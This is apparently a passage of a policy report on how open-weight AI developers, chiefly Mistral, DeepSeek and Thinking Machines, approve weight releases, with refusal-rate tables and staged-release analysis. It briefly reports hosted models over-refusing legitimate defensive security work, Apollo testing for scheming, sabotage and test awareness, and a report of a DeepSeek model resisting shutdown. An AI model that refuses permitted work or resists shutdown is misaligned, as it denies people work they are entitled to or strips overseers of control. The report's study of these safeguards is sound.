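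No open-weight release is known to have gone through this process. OpenAI lists several launches between 22 September and 4 November 2026, including GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and an image generator, and describes none of them as open-weight.

OpenAI has since arranged outside review for other purposes. On 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would place assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. They can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and staff, depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

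Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI look better than those METR accepted in 2025. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

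thezvi argues that the arrangement still falls short of a pledge Altman made in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. For open releases, the larger limitation is its subject. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use, and OpenAI has not said that assessors will examine the next decision to publish weights. If OpenAI planned another gpt-oss tomorrow, the rules it has published would still let Altman approve it without any outsider's agreement.

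## What is known about how Mistral decides?

Outsiders know very little about how Mistral decides to publish a model's weights. The French company has released open-weight models since September 2023, but no public source is known to contain a written release procedure or name a person or committee that approves releases. No insider has given an account like LeCun's of Llama 2. The available evidence consists of the documents Mistral published with its models, the pledges it signed, and assessments by other organisations. The record is fullest for Mistral Large 4, because Mistral offered it as a hosted service for 23 days in October 2026 before publishing the weights, and explained what it was doing during that period.

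### The releases of 2023

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023 by posting a BitTorrent link on X, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In the announcement, Mistral said that the version trained to follow instructions had no moderation mechanism, and that it hoped to work with users on adding guardrails. In December it released a larger model, Mixtral, in the same way, and published a blog post about it a few days later.

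Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral and its chief executive, argued on X in November 2023 that the EU's AI Act, which governments were then negotiating, should regulate products that use AI and not the models underneath. He wanted the rules for each product to depend on how risky its use is. He compared a model to the programming language C, which governments do not regulate even though criminals can write malicious software in it.

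On this view, the people who build and use an application are responsible for the harm it does, and a model's developer has much less to review before release. Comparing a model to the programming language C was reasonable for Mistral 7B, a small model that came out two months after Llama 2 and probably added little risk. The comparison works less well for a model that can supply expertise a criminal lacks, because C only helps people who already know how to program.

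### What Mistral has promised since

In May 2024 Mistral signed the same Frontier AI Safety Commitments as Meta and OpenAI. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of companies' safety frameworks, listed Mistral in March 2025 among the companies that had signed the commitment to publish one but had not yet done so. METR still listed it there in December, ten months after the deadline. No post listed on Mistral's website up to late August 2026 has a title about a safety framework. This is weak evidence that Mistral has not published one, because a company can add such a document to its legal pages without announcing it.

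Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The Code expects developers of models with systemic risk to write a safety and security framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but it does not generally require them to publish the full text, so Mistral could have complied without the public seeing anything. The Seoul pledge was to publish a framework, so by METR's account Mistral was at least very late in keeping it.

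It is also unclear whether this part of the Code covers Mistral's largest model. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the company's documents don't show how the model is classified under EU law.

Mistral may still run safety tests without a framework. Meta's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Llama 2 well before Meta had one. But without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell which test results would have stopped a release, or whether Mistral has broken any internal rules.

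### What Mistral published with three recent models

| Model | Safety tests reported | Named outside tester | Licence | Duties on whoever deploys it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 3 (December 2025) | None in the model card | None in the model card | Apache 2.0 | Not to violate other people's rights |
| Medium 3.5 (spring 2026) | Not established | Not established | Modified MIT | To keep to the licence terms |
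| Large 4 (October 2026) | Refusal of malicious hacking requests; red teaming by partners | Booz Allen, on finding flaws in source code | Modified MIT | To buy a licence before offering the model as a service |

In its model card for Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, Mistral describes the model's architecture, recommended uses, settings and benchmark results. It lists three practical limitations: specialised reasoning models may do better, models built mainly for images may do better at visual tasks, and Large 3 is hard to run efficiently. Mistral reports no tests for dangerous abilities and doesn't report how often the model refuses harmful requests.

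Mistral also apologises in the model card for not having had time to add Large 3 to Transformers, a widely used software library, and invites users to do it. Mistral evidently thought the release date mattered more than finishing that work. It is unknown whether it made a similar choice about safety tests.

NVIDIA, the chip company that distributes the model, gave more safety advice than Mistral did. On its page for the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, NVIDIA tells businesses to do additional testing with data from their own use before they deploy it. The only safety advice on Mistral's card is the sentence about other people's rights, which would cover copyright infringement but wouldn't help a hospital or a bank decide what to check.

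Much less is known about Medium 3.5. ConductAtlas' *mistral medium 35 model card*, a third-party summary, describes a document covering technical specifications, access, prices and licensing. The summary can't show whether Mistral ran safety tests or reported them elsewhere.

Mistral has disclosed just as little about the models it keeps closed. In December 2025, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral had not released, on a long list of disclosures. Its *Mistral Transparency Report* gives no points for risk evaluations, for naming outside evaluators, or for thresholds that would delay or block a release.

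These scores measure disclosure, not testing. The researchers would also have given Mistral the point for thresholds if it had said that it used none. Mistral earned points on outside security research because its terms of service state a clear policy, which is that customers may not test its products for vulnerabilities.

The researchers also quote a promise by Mistral to stress-test its models throughout development for whether they can produce child sexual abuse material. Outside tests give some reason to doubt how well such checks had worked by early 2025. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) claims that two Mistral models that handle images, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, were 60 times more prone than models from OpenAI and Anthropic to produce content that sexually exploits children, and 40 times more prone to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological and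 nuclear weapons. Enkrypt AI sells AI security products and benefits from alarming results, and such ratios can be very large when the rival models almost never fail. Still, a gap this large should have prompted Mistral to publish its own figures for later models, and the model card for Large 3 has none.

### The 23 days before the Large 4 weights

Mistral launched a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*, gave the date for the weights as 27 October. They appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days later than reported but within Mistral's deadline.

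Mistral did link the interval to safety. It said that, until the weights came out, it was red teaming the model with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities. These testers would use the same model with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* (Mistral's nickname for the model) reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete.

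This is a staged release, and giving testers a less restricted version was sensible because it is closer to what people could make from the downloaded model. It is unclear whether "expanded" capabilities means that Mistral trained the model further in hacking, which would come close to adversarial fine-tuning, or only that it blocked fewer requests.

Mistral committed to a deadline before the red teaming was finished, promising the weights by the end of the month in the same paragraph in which it announced the tests. When Altman postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests in July 2025, by contrast, he gave no new date. Mistral might have broken its promise if a partner had found something alarming, but it did not say publicly what kind of finding would have led it to do so. The tests may have been meant mainly to improve the model before a release that Mistral had already decided on.

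Mistral also used the interval to make the model stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, attributed its higher scores in coding and cyber defence to three weeks of extra training. Mistral reported that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% in the preview to 41%. Partners who began testing in early October were therefore examining a weaker model than the one Mistral published. Unless they also tested the final version, their findings could understate its abilities.

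### How dangerous is Large 4 as a hacking tool?

According to news.at, Mistral concedes that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adapted the model's safeguards accordingly. Its main published evidence is that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious hacking requests drawn from three existing test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. Mistral calls this the highest rate it has measured among open models.

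| Model | Malicious hacking requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4, final version | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51% |

The figures suggest that the extra training did not reduce refusals. They are useful to a company that wants to deploy the model as published, but Wallace and colleagues' objection to refusal rates applies if the figures are used to measure the risk of publishing the weights. It is also unclear whether Mistral tested Large 4's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons, as Meta and OpenAI did for their open models.

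Mistral's sales pitch makes the question of marginal risk more pressing. Mistral reported that the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and then repairing a real flaw in open-source software. Some hosted rivals, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored almost nothing because they refused the task. Mistral argues, fairly, that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that a provider's refusals can leave them stuck in the middle of an incident. But attackers also need to reproduce flaws. If the strongest hosted models refuse to help them, the fact that those models are more capable than Large 4 offers little reassurance.

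Other open models give Mistral a better defence. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and repair flaws, the final Large 4 scored 51%. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 57%, according to Mistral's own chart. An attacker could already download two models that were at least as good by this measure, so the added risk may have been small. The same rising baseline also helped OpenAI, and the argument has the same weakness here.

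### What Mistral leaves to its users

Since 2023 Mistral has added protections to its models, but it still leaves much of the responsibility to whoever runs them. It presents Large 4 as a way for organisations to do advanced security work under their own policies. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) announced a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules the user writes in plain language. A company can run it on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory to moderate its own service.

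Large 4 has a stricter licence than Large 3, but the known restriction is commercial. According to news.at, users may retrain the model and use it in their business, but need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. This protects Mistral's hosting revenue, which the company has good reason to want after raising three billion euros from investors in September 2026.

### Approval, independence and disclosure

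It is not known who approved each release. Mensch presented Large 4 to journalists, and as chief executive he may well have had the final say, but presenting the model is not evidence that he approved it. By 6 October, when Mistral promised to publish the weights, someone had decided to do so. It is also unknown whether that person then looked at the red-team results and could still have stopped the release.

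Little is known about whether Mistral's models get independent review before release. Mistral isn't known to have an internal review body like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders helped test Large 4, but many of them had reasons to want the model. Mistral says in the release post that it worked with cybersecurity vendors to test how well the model reproduces and repairs security flaws, which is closer to product testing than to a review of its dangers. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, praised the model's ability to find flaws at an attractive cost and said it could adapt the model for its clients. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, gets access to a specialised version.

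State authorities could be more impartial, though Mistral also sells to governments. The best-placed institution it has named is ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Mistral says is testing open and closed models for hacking ability. That work could inform later decisions, but ENISA is not known to have reviewed the decision to publish Large 4. The red-team partners' terms are also unknown, including whether they could publish criticism.

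Mistral disclosed more about safety for Large 4 than it did in the card for Large 3. It announced the red teaming in advance, published refusal rates and acknowledged that the model could help attackers. It left other points undisclosed, possibly because state authorities insisted on secrecy, staff didn't write down their reasoning, or the results were unflattering. Companies usually publicise good safety results, as Mistral did with its refusal rate, so a missing result is a mild reason for concern, though it doesn't show whether Mistral ran the test.

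## Who approves open releases at Chinese developers?

Since December 2026, DeepSeek has had a written rule that an ethics committee must approve its most capable open-weight releases. Before that, it published some of the world's best-known open models without any public rule on who had to approve them. Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Z.AI made notable release decisions in 2026, and reporters have described the decisions but not who inside the companies made them. The Chinese government could stop any of these releases, so it is uncertain how far the decisions were the companies' own.

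### DeepSeek's record before the policy

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It described both models' training methods and benchmark scores in unusual detail, but did not report whether either could help somebody make a weapon or break into a network. In September 2025, eight months after R1's release, Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper with added safety results, mostly from tests of how the model responded to harmful requests. DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, about as safe as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said that a separate risk control system made it safer. That system isn't included with the downloadable weights.

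The same month, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had run internal evaluations of severe risks, citing a person familiar with the matter. DeepSeek did not publish the results. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* added that the scope and timing of the evaluation were unknown and that DeepSeek could not be reached for comment.

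DeepSeek released V3.2 that December with no safety tests in its system card. Three months earlier, an unnamed source had given some reason to think that DeepSeek tested more than it disclosed, but this doesn't show that anybody tested V3.2. Transformer wrote that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that later ones would be.

Chang and Hsiao attribute the secrecy partly to Beijing's caution, which leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. The South China Morning Post also noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such findings. If a Chinese developer publishes nothing about severe risks, that is therefore weaker evidence that it ran no tests than it would be for OpenAI.

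DeepSeek's document for users, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, describes how the company trains its models, commits it to "an open-source approach" and promises to protect users' right to know. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* reported that DeepSeek also warned of abuse and of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. These disclosures are mostly warnings for users, and they do not explain how DeepSeek decides that a model is safe to publish. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company no points for disclosing how it acquires its training data, so outsiders also have little information about what it filtered out.

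### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a summary of its policy on systemic risk in the transparency section of its website. Two months earlier, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek describes the policy as its internal framework for assessing and managing its models, according to the National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper.

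The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines manipulation as changing people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion or deception, and loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. Meta's 2025 framework covered neither manipulation nor loss of control.

DeepSeek assesses publishing a model's weights separately from releasing the model through its website and API. According to Yicai's Chinese-language report, the fullest account of the summary, this is because server-side filters don't come with a download. DeepSeek therefore has to switch those filters off and run tests in all four areas for every model it proposes to open.

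DeepSeek runs three kinds of test, according to the technology site of Phoenix, a Chinese news company. Capability tests measure what a model can do, propensity tests measure what it tends to do, and mitigation tests measure whether the safeguards work. DeepSeek tests propensity because a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to is different from one that does. This distinction is sensible for a hosted service but less reassuring for published weights, because anyone who can retrain the model can change its tendencies. Testing without server filters is also a milder check than adversarial fine-tuning, since the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. None of the press accounts mentions any plan by DeepSeek to train those refusals away before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

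After testing, DeepSeek places the model at one of three levels in each risk area. It defines the levels by comparison with other developers' models.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models offered through controlled channels | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval |
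| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | Publication is barred unless red-line analysis shows enough margin of safety and DeepSeek records this internally; approval is also needed |

DeepSeek's red-line analysis estimates how much risk remains after safeguards and how far that is from the red line, the level of risk DeepSeek will not accept. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability.

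The policy is based on the assumption that DeepSeek will keep publishing weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the company defended open release as good for research, economic innovation, transparency and society's defences, and said the framework was meant to preserve those benefits while managing the risks. For L3 models, though, the default is not to publish, and anyone who wants to release one must justify it. In 2025, Meta gave its leadership team no such default for models below the "high" level.

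### A model that is weak in biology and strong at hacking

Suppose DeepSeek wants to open a new model and scores it, with the filters off, on two 100-point tests. The scores here are invented.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest open-weight model | 70 | 55 |
| Strongest hosted model | 85 | 72 |
| DeepSeek's new model | 64 | 74 |
| Level | L1 | L3 |

The model needs only to pass the ordinary safety assessments in biology, but it has beaten the best hosted model at hacking, so DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin below its red line before it can publish the weights. It can't release a model's biology capabilities without its hacking capabilities, so in practice the release depends on the hacking result.

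The company could still offer the model through its API, which it assesses separately and where its filters work. Or it could retrain the model without material on offensive hacking. If the hacking score fell to 60, the model would be at L2, and the committee would still have to approve it after a red-line analysis. At 50, it would be at L1 in both areas, and the rules as reported would not require the committee's approval. Someone who downloaded that version might restore part of the lost ability with further training, so the company has reason to test for that before accepting the lower score.

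The comparison point also changes when rivals release stronger open models, a problem OpenAI faced with gpt-oss. If a rival released an open model that scored 76 at hacking, DeepSeek's unchanged model, still at 74, would drop from L3 to L1.

L1 is the weakest part of the scheme, because a model can be rated L1 and still be dangerous. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, ranked the August 2026 version of V4 Pro below the strongest open-weight models in every area it tested, so the model would probably have been L1 throughout. Concordia AI also found that the model scored above human baselines on some biology tests and could help users find and exploit software flaws, and warned that lower capability does not necessarily mean lower risk once a model is in use. OpenAI's threshold for High at least would not depend on what rivals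 had published. DeepSeek's red lines may set a similarly fixed limit for L2 and L3, but the press accounts describe no red-line analysis for L1.

DeepSeek's own releases count too, so if one of its models becomes the strongest open one in a risk area, any successor that performs at least as well in that area will be L2 or higher and have to go to the committee.

### The ethics committee

DeepSeek has made its AI science and technology ethics committee responsible for overseeing and carrying out the policy. The committee's seven or more members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to publish the weights of any model at L2 or L3.

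This is a stronger formal role than OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendations the chief executive may reject. It also differs from Meta's procedure of April 2026, in which the executive who leads model development gives final approval. Formally, a group has to agree at DeepSeek, but some of its members build the models and some sell them. As far as the accounts show, none has to come from outside the company. Yicai doubted whether companies will follow safety rules they write for themselves when those rules conflict with commercial interests.

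DeepSeek published a summary, and press accounts of it leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the committee's independence. They omit the committee's members and voting procedure, the reference models and tests that set the levels, the red lines, and the margin that counts as sufficient. They also omit who assigns a model its level, which may matter more than the vote because a model placed at L1 does not need the committee's approval. If the model team does the scoring, it can in effect decide whether the committee's approval is required.

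It is also unclear whether Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, sits on the committee or can overrule it. He still controlled the company after a funding round with 31 investors, according to a Yicai headline in November 2026. Management has seats on the committee, and an owner who can replace the managers can influence them without a formal veto. The reasoning behind an L3 release should be in the internal record, which outsiders don't see.

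No release is yet known to have gone through the procedure. DeepSeek released its earlier models before the policy, though it may have used parts of the policy before disclosing it.

### Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and Z.AI

While DeepSeek was writing rules, other Chinese developers were weakening the hacking abilities of new models or withholding their weights, Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson wrote in November 2026.

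| Company | Decision in 2026 | Were the weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Launched the latest flagship Qwen model as a closed model | No |
| Tencent | Reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 before its release in November | Not stated |
| Moonshot AI | Reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not stated |
| Z.AI | Reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems | Yes, in August |

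Ding and Anderson name no person or committee behind any of the four decisions. The closest they come is a remark by Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who told an audience in Hong Kong that models' ability in hacking, and soon in biology, "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm." His senior role and the fit between his view and what Tencent did with Hy4 make him a plausible influence on that decision, but he did not say that he made it.

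The four companies took different precautions. Alibaba kept control of its model by withholding the weights. Tencent and Moonshot tried to make their models less useful to attackers. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on offensive hacking from the training data was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no method eliminates the risk. Removing this material can also handicap defenders, as Mistral argues refusals do, although Ding and Anderson report that the new Chinese models have better defensive skills.

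Before releasing its model, Z.AI looked for weaknesses that the model could expose and told the organisations concerned so that they could repair them first. This works only for the flaws that Z.AI found, because attackers who have the weights can keep looking for others indefinitely.

Alibaba may have had reasons other than safety for keeping its latest flagship closed. The company has changed its mind about open releases several times within a year. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that it kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, then went back to publishing weights with Qwen 3.8 while asking outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue. He thinks Alibaba most likely kept the Qwen 3.6 model closed for business reasons. Its very large cloud service lets it serve customers itself and sell them other things, which start-ups such as Moonshot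 are less able to do. The latest flagship could be closed for the same reasons, but it could equally be a response to hacking risk or to the government, and nobody at Alibaba is quoted on the point.

Money also influenced how Moonshot opened its previous model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The weights were free to download, but a company that used them to run a platform for other businesses needed a paid agreement if its total sales passed $20 million in any 12 months. Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay* linked the terms to Chinese AI companies' difficulty earning money from cheap or free services. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people will use it through Moonshot or a licensed host.

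Tencent and Z.AI have also recently hired outside evaluators, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026), a newspaper report on DeepSeek's latest outside assessment. The report does not say whether those evaluators saw the models before release or could have delayed a release.

### How the state bears on the choice

China's research ethics rules probably explain how DeepSeek structured its committee. Under the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, in force since December 2023, organisations that do ethically sensitive research in fields such as AI must set up an ethics committee. The committee must have at least seven members, including a chair, vice-chairs and someone from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's committee matches the requirements for minimum size and officers. Press accounts mention outsiders only as invited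 experts, though DeepSeek may have appointed an outside member.

The Measures cover the ethics of research projects and don't regulate when a company may publish a model's weights. DeepSeek seems to have taken a committee it was already expected to have by law and given it authority over releases. If so, the committee's power to refuse L2 and L3 releases is better evidence of DeepSeek's caution than its mere existence.

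In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce also proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Large language models that the authorities consider "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad. Ding and Anderson don't explain whether publishing weights would count as an export, but weights that anyone can download are hard to keep inside China. A developer that expected the ban to pass would have good reason to remove hacking ability from its models or keep its best model closed.

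"World-leading" is also close to DeepSeek's definition of L3, so a model that matched the best hosted models could need the committee's approval and also fall under the export rules. But the two tests have different purposes. DeepSeek's committee is supposed to ask whether publication would be too dangerous, whereas Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking groups in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees these abilities as strategic assets. Such a government might block a harmless model because it is valuable, or approve a risky one that it does not consider valuable.

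Planning officials have sent less specific signals. Early in November the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planner, said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers and meant to build security into the development process. That month the government also warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and could threaten humanity's survival, Hoje Macau reported. A few weeks later DeepSeek published its policy, which includes loss of control as one of four risk areas. The timing suggests the company knew officials' concerns, though such a policy would probably have taken longer than a few weeks to write.

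Until then, the state's influence had mostly favoured openness. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that government support had contributed substantially to the rise of Chinese open-weight models, and cautioned that this support might not last. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) describes how China's leaders became more confident after R1, invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and urged local governments to put AI to use. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", but also for security and controllability. Webster sees an unresolved tension between these aims, and thinks it is a mistake to notice only the call for openness.

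### Whether these were internal decisions

Webster argues that officials can't have considered the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because the government could have stopped it and did not. That inference is reasonable if officials examined the models closely. If they didn't, the releases show only that nobody intervened. In either case, it doesn't follow that officials approved the models. But because officials could have blocked the releases, the companies had a reason to consider their wishes, and perhaps did so without being asked.

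He expects officials to restrict open releases only when risks that can't be reduced outweigh the economic and diplomatic benefits. He also thinks they may feel they have time, since the leading Chinese models are said to be about six months behind American ones, so any new kind of disaster should happen in the United States first. He wrote this in August, before the Ministry of Commerce proposed its draft. The draft suggests that the balance of risks and benefits was shifting sooner than his account might suggest, at least for hacking.

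Z.AI reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned affected organisations by August, two months before the export proposal, so the proposal can't have prompted either step, although Z.AI may have had earlier, private advice. Tencent released Hy4 in November, after the proposal. Ding and Anderson present the companies' restraint as following the government's signals, but they don't report that an official ordered any of it. Tencent also had other reasons to be careful, since American companies were restricting their best hacking models at the same time and its chief scientist had worked at OpenAI.

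The decisions appear to be internal in the sense that company staff made them and no report shows an official approving a particular model, but that does not make them independent of the state. DeepSeek's policy is the best documented among Chinese developers, and the committee's approval is the last step before publication in press accounts of it. Those accounts mention no government approval, but a company in Hangzhou would hardly need to put the government's power to block a release in writing.

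## How do other developers of open-weight models decide?

Thinking Machines has published more of its reasoning about open release than most developers, but has not named the people who decide. Microsoft is the clearest example of a company that published a model without a check its own rules required. Google and Nvidia also release open-weight models. Both earn most of their money in other ways, so publishing weights costs them less than it would cost a company that depends on selling access to its models.

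### The two questions at Thinking Machines

Before it publishes weights, Thinking Machines considers whether the model is safe and whether the ecosystem is ready for it. It uses "ecosystem" to mean everyone who would have to cope with misuse, including organisations that run vulnerable software and researchers who build defences.

The company judges the model by which harmful tasks it can complete, how easily people can get and use it, and what happens if somebody removes its guardrails. It relies on tests, which it calls an imperfect stand-in for what a model could do in the real world.

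To judge the ecosystem, it looks at layers of defence. Organisations can repair their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers can build AI tools that strengthen defences on a large scale. Its judgement can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a model can find a thousand serious flaws in widely used software. Publishing it in January would hand those flaws to attackers, but by December the software makers might have fixed most of them.

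Unlike the baseline for marginal risk, which rises whenever a rival publishes a stronger model, readiness improves only when defenders do.

The company's rule is to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to widen access, but the company doesn't say how much evidence is enough. It says it hasn't settled how to measure readiness, how uncertainty should affect the decision, or what should make it pause. It calls the post a high-level framework and promises a more detailed one with access criteria and stop conditions.

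The post is dated 31 July 2026, a day after the release of Inkling-Small and about two weeks after the release of Inkling, so it can't show that staff asked themselves the two questions in this form before either release.

### What the company tested

The company relied mainly on marginal risk for Inkling because neither model was among the most capable available. It regarded low marginal risk as necessary but not sufficient for release, and also considered whether the models' handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility could make harmful abilities easier to use.

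Its internal tests covered three areas. Staff tested what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could use that knowledge in realistic settings. They tried direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model operates software tools. They also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reports that both models performed in line with other open-weight models in all three areas, but its post doesn't include scores for the weapons and hacking tests.

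Of the four outside testers, Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how Inkling treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

The model cards also include scores on FORTRESS, a safety test with harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A high score on the harmful requests means a safer model, and a high score on the harmless ones means fewer needless refusals. The scores below come from the Inkling card on Hugging Face and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

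| Model | Weights | Harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0 | 95.9 |
| Inkling-Small | Open | 71.6 | 96.9 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | Open | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6 | 97.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4 | 98.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0 | 55.1 |

Inkling scored well for an open model without refusing everything that sounded suspicious. But like Mistral's refusal rates, these scores apply only to the model as published.

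The company's adversarial fine-tuning may have been narrower than OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Its cards describe only versions with their refusals suppressed. Testing those versions shows what a model already knows, but not what an attacker could add by training it on specialist material. The company may have done more than the cards describe, since its post calls the work a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities".

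Inkling-Small is the harder case because it is cheaper to run than Inkling, about as capable, and somewhat less resistant to harmful requests. It has 276 billion parameters to Inkling's 975 billion, and a compressed version needs about 180 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single top-end Nvidia processor can supply in some configurations. It also does better than Inkling on several tests, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, where it solved 80.2% of the problems and Inkling solved 77.6%. Thinking Machines says that it considered accessibility, but it uses the same wording for the conclusion in both cards and doesn't discuss the difference.

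The company's confidence also varies between documents. In the post, it concludes that releasing Inkling was "not likely" to add material risk, while Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* states flatly that the model presented no risk of material uplift beyond what was already available. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the company also reports that both models sometimes comply with harmful requests framed indirectly or as role-play. It sensibly recommends that businesses add their own filters, but an attacker won't add them.

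Thinking Machines treats filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data as an open research question, since a model that reasons well might work out what the developer removed. In the cards it says only that its data processing "may include" filtering for safety, so readers can't tell whether it filtered hazardous science out of Inkling's training data.

### Staged release, and what happened with Inkling

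Thinking Machines proposes staged release as a way to get defenders ready for a capable model. Defenders learn to cope with such a model by working with it, but anyone who gets access could also misuse it, so access would start with the people most likely to help.

Trusted defenders would first use the model through a hosted service to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview by giving a small group of organisations early access. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the hosted model to build protective tools, and vetted researchers could examine its inner workings. After that, the public would get monitored access, which would show the developer what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are removed. Publishing the weights is the last possible stage, but the company says the sequence need not reach it.

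Hosted fine-tuning is the most distinctive stage. Customers retrain the model on their own data while the developer keeps the weights, monitors use and can cut off access. This is riskier than an ordinary hosted service, because customers can change the model's behaviour, but less risky than letting them download the weights. Thinking Machines sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the company's description of Inkling as a good base for customisation, partly because it is available on Tinker. Although this doesn't make its argument wrong, the company has a commercial interest both in publishing models that people want to adapt and in persuading other developers that hosted fine-tuning is a responsible middle stage.

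The company did not take Inkling through these stages in public. Axios reported at launch that the full weights were on Hugging Face and the model was live on Tinker, so the public got monitored access and downloadable weights at the same time. The four testing organisations had earlier access, but this was narrower than the stages the company describes. The company followed the stages more closely with Inkling-Small, which it previewed on 15 July, holding back the weights until it had finished testing.

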